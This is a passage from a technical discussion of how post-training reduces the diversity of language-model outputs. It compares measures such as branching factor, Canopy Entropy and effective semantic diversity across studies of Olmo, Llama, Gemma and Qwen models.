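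This shows that a base model can reach a low branching factor without changing its weights. It is weaker evidence that style is responsible, because some of the supplied words may have contained part of the answer. The procedure also supplies words where the base model is uncertain, and a word from any source might narrow what follows there. Inserting words sampled from the base model itself at the same positions would be a useful control.

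*The Price of Format* (2025) reports that chat templates, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, also significantly reduce the variety of meanings and topics in assistants' replies. Yang and colleagues used these templates for the assistants, so the templates may account for part of the gap they measured.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) present evidence that the loss of diversity is not purely stylistic in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, on 15 tasks. The Vendi score, an effective number of answers based on the similarity of their embeddings, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 after full post-training. Variety of wording stayed stable or increased. In story writing, for example, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance between embeddings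 fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If post-training had only taught the model stock phrases, the wording should have become more uniform.

A model can give similar answers without having a firm preference. On contested questions about values, one version of Olmo still gave answers that tended to contradict each other, even though their embeddings had become much more alike. The researchers can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a range of views or mere inconsistency, but either way the model had not settled on one position. A model can also concentrate its probability on an outcome without any reason to prefer it, as with the die rolls that nearly always came up 4.

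The stage at which variety disappears points to the training data. The table gives the change in the average distance between embeddings at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
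| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The reasoning version learned from examples written by only two other models, while the direct-answer version learned from more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this probably explains the difference at the first stage, though the comparison isn't fully controlled because the direct-answer version's fine-tuning started from the reasoning version. When they made the reasoning version answer without reasoning, its accuracy on hard tasks fell but its answers didn't regain their variety, so the written reasoning had not caused the loss of variety.

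With other training recipes, a different stage can reduce the branching factor most. In OLMo-2, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples reduced the branching factor more than preference tuning did in the 7-billion-parameter model (42% against 21%), but less in the 13-billion-parameter model (15% against 26%).

None of these studies compared the base model and the assistant at a decision token, which would be a more direct test. A fixed opening and labelled options would remove most of the uncertainty about style. If the effective number over the labels fell after post-training, and the same option was the most probable in every order and wording, the preference would have become firmer. If the number fell but the most probable option changed with the order or wording, the model would only have become more sensitive to the prompt.

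### Canopy Entropy and the length of responses

Post-training also changes how much a model writes, which complicates any figure per token. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that earlier comparisons overlooked this. Their alternative, Canopy Entropy, adds up the next-token entropies along a response instead of averaging them, and counts stopping as one of the options at each position:

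CE = average over responses of (H1 + H2 + ... + HN)

Here N is the length of the response, which can vary. The expression provably equals the joint entropy of the length and the text, given the prompt. The exponential of this entropy is the effective number of complete responses.

One of their examples shows how much the result depends on the method of averaging. Half the time, a model writes an essay of two words, each chosen from 100 equally likely words. The other half, it writes ten words, each chosen from two equally likely words. The branching factor gives every essay equal weight, so it is the square root of 100 × 2, or about 14. Canopy Entropy is 8.76 nats, or about 6,400 effective essays. Dividing it by the average length of six words and taking the exponential gives 4.3 options per word, which is lower because most of the words are in the long essays, where each word has only two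 options.

Cheng and colleagues compared base models with assistants from three families on four tasks, using 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. The branching factor fell in all 12 comparisons, by 6% to 82%. Canopy Entropy fell in 10 of them. Some of the results were:

| Model and task | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, assistant | Canopy Entropy, base (nats) | Canopy Entropy, assistant (nats) |
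|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 1.23 | 1.16 | 56 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.31 | 1.51 | 458 | 108 |
| Gemma-3-12B, coding | 3.24 | 1.04 | 492 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stories | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma-3-12B, stories | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

In the last row, the assistant had far fewer options per token but a larger total. The published figures imply that its responses averaged about 1,120 tokens, compared with 330 for the base model. Base models sometimes treated a request as unfinished text and added only a short fragment, so the two models were not always doing the same task.

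The larger total depends on the number of tokens counted and on the prompt. These figures include only the 100 most probable tokens at each position. Counting 5,000 reduced Gemma's increase on stories from 29% to 4%, which is within the margin of error. With five worked examples in the prompt, Canopy Entropy fell in all 12 comparisons. The branching factor still fell under both changes.

Cheng and colleagues also examined how entropy per token relates to variety of meaning, which they measured as the average distance between the embeddings of a prompt's responses. After controlling for task and response length, a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy per token raised the log-odds of this distance by 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for assistants. At average entropy, the assistants' responses varied less in meaning than the base models' did. They conclude that post-training reduces uncertainty,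 but that a larger share of what remains concerns meaning.

Variety of meaning rose more steeply with entropy in assistants than in base models. This would fit a narrower style, since removing uncertainty about wording would leave a larger share about content. But the assistants mostly had much lower entropy, so a single curve for both kinds of model would produce the same difference if variety rises steeply at low entropy and then levels off. The assistants' slope was still 2.8 to 4.6 times the base models' slope with other embeddings and another measure of variety, but those checks also assumed that variety rises linearly with entropy within each group. Comparing base models and assistants over the same range of entropy would be more convincing.

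### Counting only usable responses

Some of the variety that post-training removes is worthless. For example, a base model may write 32 different programs, none of which runs. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore used a measure they call effective semantic diversity, which accounts for whether the outputs are usable. They gave Llama models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs had the same meaning if their results matched on all the inputs.

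In its simplest form, the measure is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number sampled. With 32 samples, a base model that writes 8 valid programs, all different, scores 8/32, or 25%. An assistant that writes 28 valid programs of 12 kinds scores 12/32, or 37.5%, although it repeats itself more.

One study found that preference-tuned models had higher effective semantic diversity than base models or models fine-tuned only on examples, despite less variety in wording and program structure. The advantage came from writing more valid programs. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the models fine-tuned only on examples.

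The main comparison used a score based on pairs of programs. The score's published formula counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so a model could score well by mixing invalid programs with copies of one valid program. The separate analysis of valid programs avoids this problem.

For creative writing, a language model judged both quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models again scored higher when the score accounted for quality, but here their wording was more varied than that of base models. Without the adjustment for quality, the judge rated their stories as much more alike than those of base models.

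For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. About 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. The rest came from removing wrong answers. A lower effective number can therefore mean that the model has become more accurate, as well as that its preferences have become firmer or its style narrower.

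### One decision in a long text

The branching factor, like perplexity over a whole response, averages over all the tokens, so even a perfect comparison of branching factors would reveal little about a particular choice. Suppose a reply has 99 tokens with only one possible option each, and one token that is equally likely to be "a" or "b". The branching factor is 2^(1/100), or about 1.007, although the effective number of options at that one token is 2. If that token had 100 equally likely options instead, the branching factor would still be only about 1.047.

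The average can mislead in the other direction too, as other versions of the reply show:

| Choice at the decision token | Effective options at each of the other 99 tokens | Effective options at the decision token | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 2.00 | 1.007 |
| Certain | 2 | 1.00 | 1.986 |
| Even | 4 | 2.00 | 3.972 |
| Even | 1.2 | 2.00 | 1.206 |
| Certain | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.198 |

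In the second row, the model is certain of its choice but has two ways to write each of the other tokens. The third row could represent a base model, and the last two rows could represent assistants made from it. One assistant is as undecided as the base model and the other is certain, yet their branching factors differ by only 0.008. Yang and colleagues report sampling variation of about 0.01 in their own estimates, so they could easily miss this difference.

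Adding up the entropies, as Canopy Entropy does, avoids dividing by length, but the decision is still a tiny part of the total. An even choice between two options contributes 0.693 nats, while the Llama assistant's stories had a total entropy of 471 nats.

Tracking the branching factor along the text helps only if the windows are short enough. Yang and colleagues calculated it over every five tokens. In a window that size, an even choice between two tokens, with the other four tokens forced, would give a branching factor of 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. The result would be lower if the choice came at different positions in different responses, because most responses would then have only forced tokens in that window.

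They also acknowledge that the same branching factor can describe very different trees. In their example, one model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of two steps. Another chooses among four equally likely tokens at the first step, and its second token is then forced. Both have a branching factor of 2, but if the first token is the decision token, the effective number of options at the decision is 2 for the first model and 4 for the second.
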